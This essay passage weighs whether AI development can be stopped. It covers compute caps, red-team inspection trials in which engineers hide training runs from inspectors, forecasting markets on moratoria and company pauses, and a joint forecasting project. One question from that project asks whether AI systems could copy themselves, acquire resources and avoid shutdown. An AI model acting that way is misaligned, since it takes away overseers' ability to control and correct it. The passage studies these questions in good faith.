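The prediction about a run below 10²² FLOP does not depend on what governments do, because the proposed international agreement would leave runs of that size unmonitored. Today's largest runs are at least 10,000 times bigger. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about four years at Ho's best guess of their rate, and in more than eight at the 2024 estimate. The deadline falls between those two times, so the estimates imply different outcomes. If a run that small matched today's best model, it would damage the case for compute caps, but it would not prove that AI is unstoppable, because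 matching that model is still a long way from building superintelligence.

The inspection trials would not need a treaty either. One team of engineers would hide training runs in some data centres and leave others doing ordinary work, and a second team would try to find the hidden runs. The rules would have to limit false alarms, because inspectors could otherwise find every hidden run by accusing every data centre. A government might hide a run better than the engineers could, so the hiding team should include people who have worked in intelligence.

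The shared bet is the most informative because it tests whether people can halt AI development once they have decided to try. At the invented breaking rates used earlier, a halt would have a 22% chance of lasting three years if AI is unstoppable and an 86% chance if it is not. Someone who began 80% confident in irreversibility should fall to about 51% if the halt lasted and rise to about 96% if it broke. Someone who moved only a fifth as far as they should, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, would still be 74% confident after the halt had lasted three years. If no such halt begins by the end of 2030, the bet is void.

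The word "halt" needs careful rules so that strangers can agree on whether one has happened. A good model is *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a question on Manifold, a play-money betting site. The moratorium must be binding, apply to frontier systems, and have real means of enforcement, such as inspections or chip controls. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it on everyone else. If it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce it, the answer defaults to no. The question's one weakness for the present purpose is that governments could satisfy it by adopting a moratorium that somebody then broke.

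### What forecasters expect

Traders on that small market put the chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus are more doubtful. In 2026, they gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. They also gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030.

The second deadline is a year later but the probability is lower, likely because a signed treaty is harder to achieve than an agreement. Weaker wording raises the probability. An older set of questions, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, asks about any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", which might include one that only required governments to count chips. Forecasters gave a 16% chance that both countries would be parties to such a treaty by 2030, and 25% by 2035.

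All of these are forecasts of what governments will do, so people on either side could accept them.

Before OpenAI's pause in 2026, forecasters had also considered whether a leading company would pause. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether one of them would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The community put the chance at 2.5%. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduced the rules, which allowed a pause of any length, and traders there put the chance at 12%.

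Another market, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, had a later deadline and looser terms. It covers a pause in "any AI research training or development" before 1 January 2027, with The New York Times as the judge. Traders at one point put the chance at 13%. OpenAI's pauses appear to meet those terms easily. By 10 October 2026, soon after OpenAI's second pause, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, as 24/7 Wall St. noted in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but traders evidently no longer thought a company's pause far-fetched.

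In an earlier forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. The steps included a 70% chance that humans would not choose to stall the technology and a 90% chance that early AGI systems would not stall it either, for instance by warning people to slow down.

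The other 30% includes delays as well as a halt, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the timetable so tight that even a short delay could push AI past 2043. They also estimated it on the assumption that the technology was already well on its way, since they expected governments to take regulation much more seriously once people could see it coming. Even if they had been certain that humans would not stall AI, their overall estimate would have risen only from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

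They supported their 70% with technologies that people invented but did not fully use, including biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning and human embryo editing. Barnett and colleagues would set aside nuclear power and cloning, and could probably find reasons to exclude the others. Each exclusion might be sensible, but the more cases they excluded after seeing the outcome, the less useful their rule would be for predicting what happens with the next technology.

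The best-known joint project between people who disagree about AI risk shows how hard it is to find events that would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, describe bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views the most.

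Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about one point. Many of their disagreements were apparently about the distant future, or about how the world works in general, and no event before 2030 would settle those.

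That project was about how dangerous AI is. A similar project on whether people can stop it might do better, because much of that disagreement concerns things engineers can test within a few years, such as hidden training runs and the efficiency of small runs. The founders of Mechanize and the drafters of the international agreement would make good opponents. They could begin by negotiating the shared bet in the table.

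### What a missed deadline proves

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. Someone who said in 2024 that no leading company would pause its largest training runs before 2026 could still fairly claim to have been right, because the pause came almost nine months after the deadline. But anyone who concluded on 1 January 2026 that no company would ever pause would have been wrong that same year.

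A missed deadline refutes the dated version of a claim but not the general one. If nobody has matched today's best model below 10²² FLOP by the end of 2030, somebody may still do it in 2032. If inspectors are still failing their trials in 2029, a better sensor may arrive the next year. Those whose prediction failed should still become less confident in the general claim, and more so the more strongly it implied the dated one.

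Losing a bet with a fixed end date may not settle the wider dispute. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, bet the more optimistic economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich kept his general view. He had some reason to blame his choice of decade, because later analyses found that he would have won over many other ten-year periods.

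Ehrlich's defence would be harder to accept if he had lost three such bets in a row. The same goes for anyone who keeps moving the date by which AI will prove unstoppable, or by which governments will act. Each new deadline may be reasonable in itself. A public list of the old deadlines, with the confidence stated for each at the time, would let others see how often the date has moved and decide how much to trust the next one.
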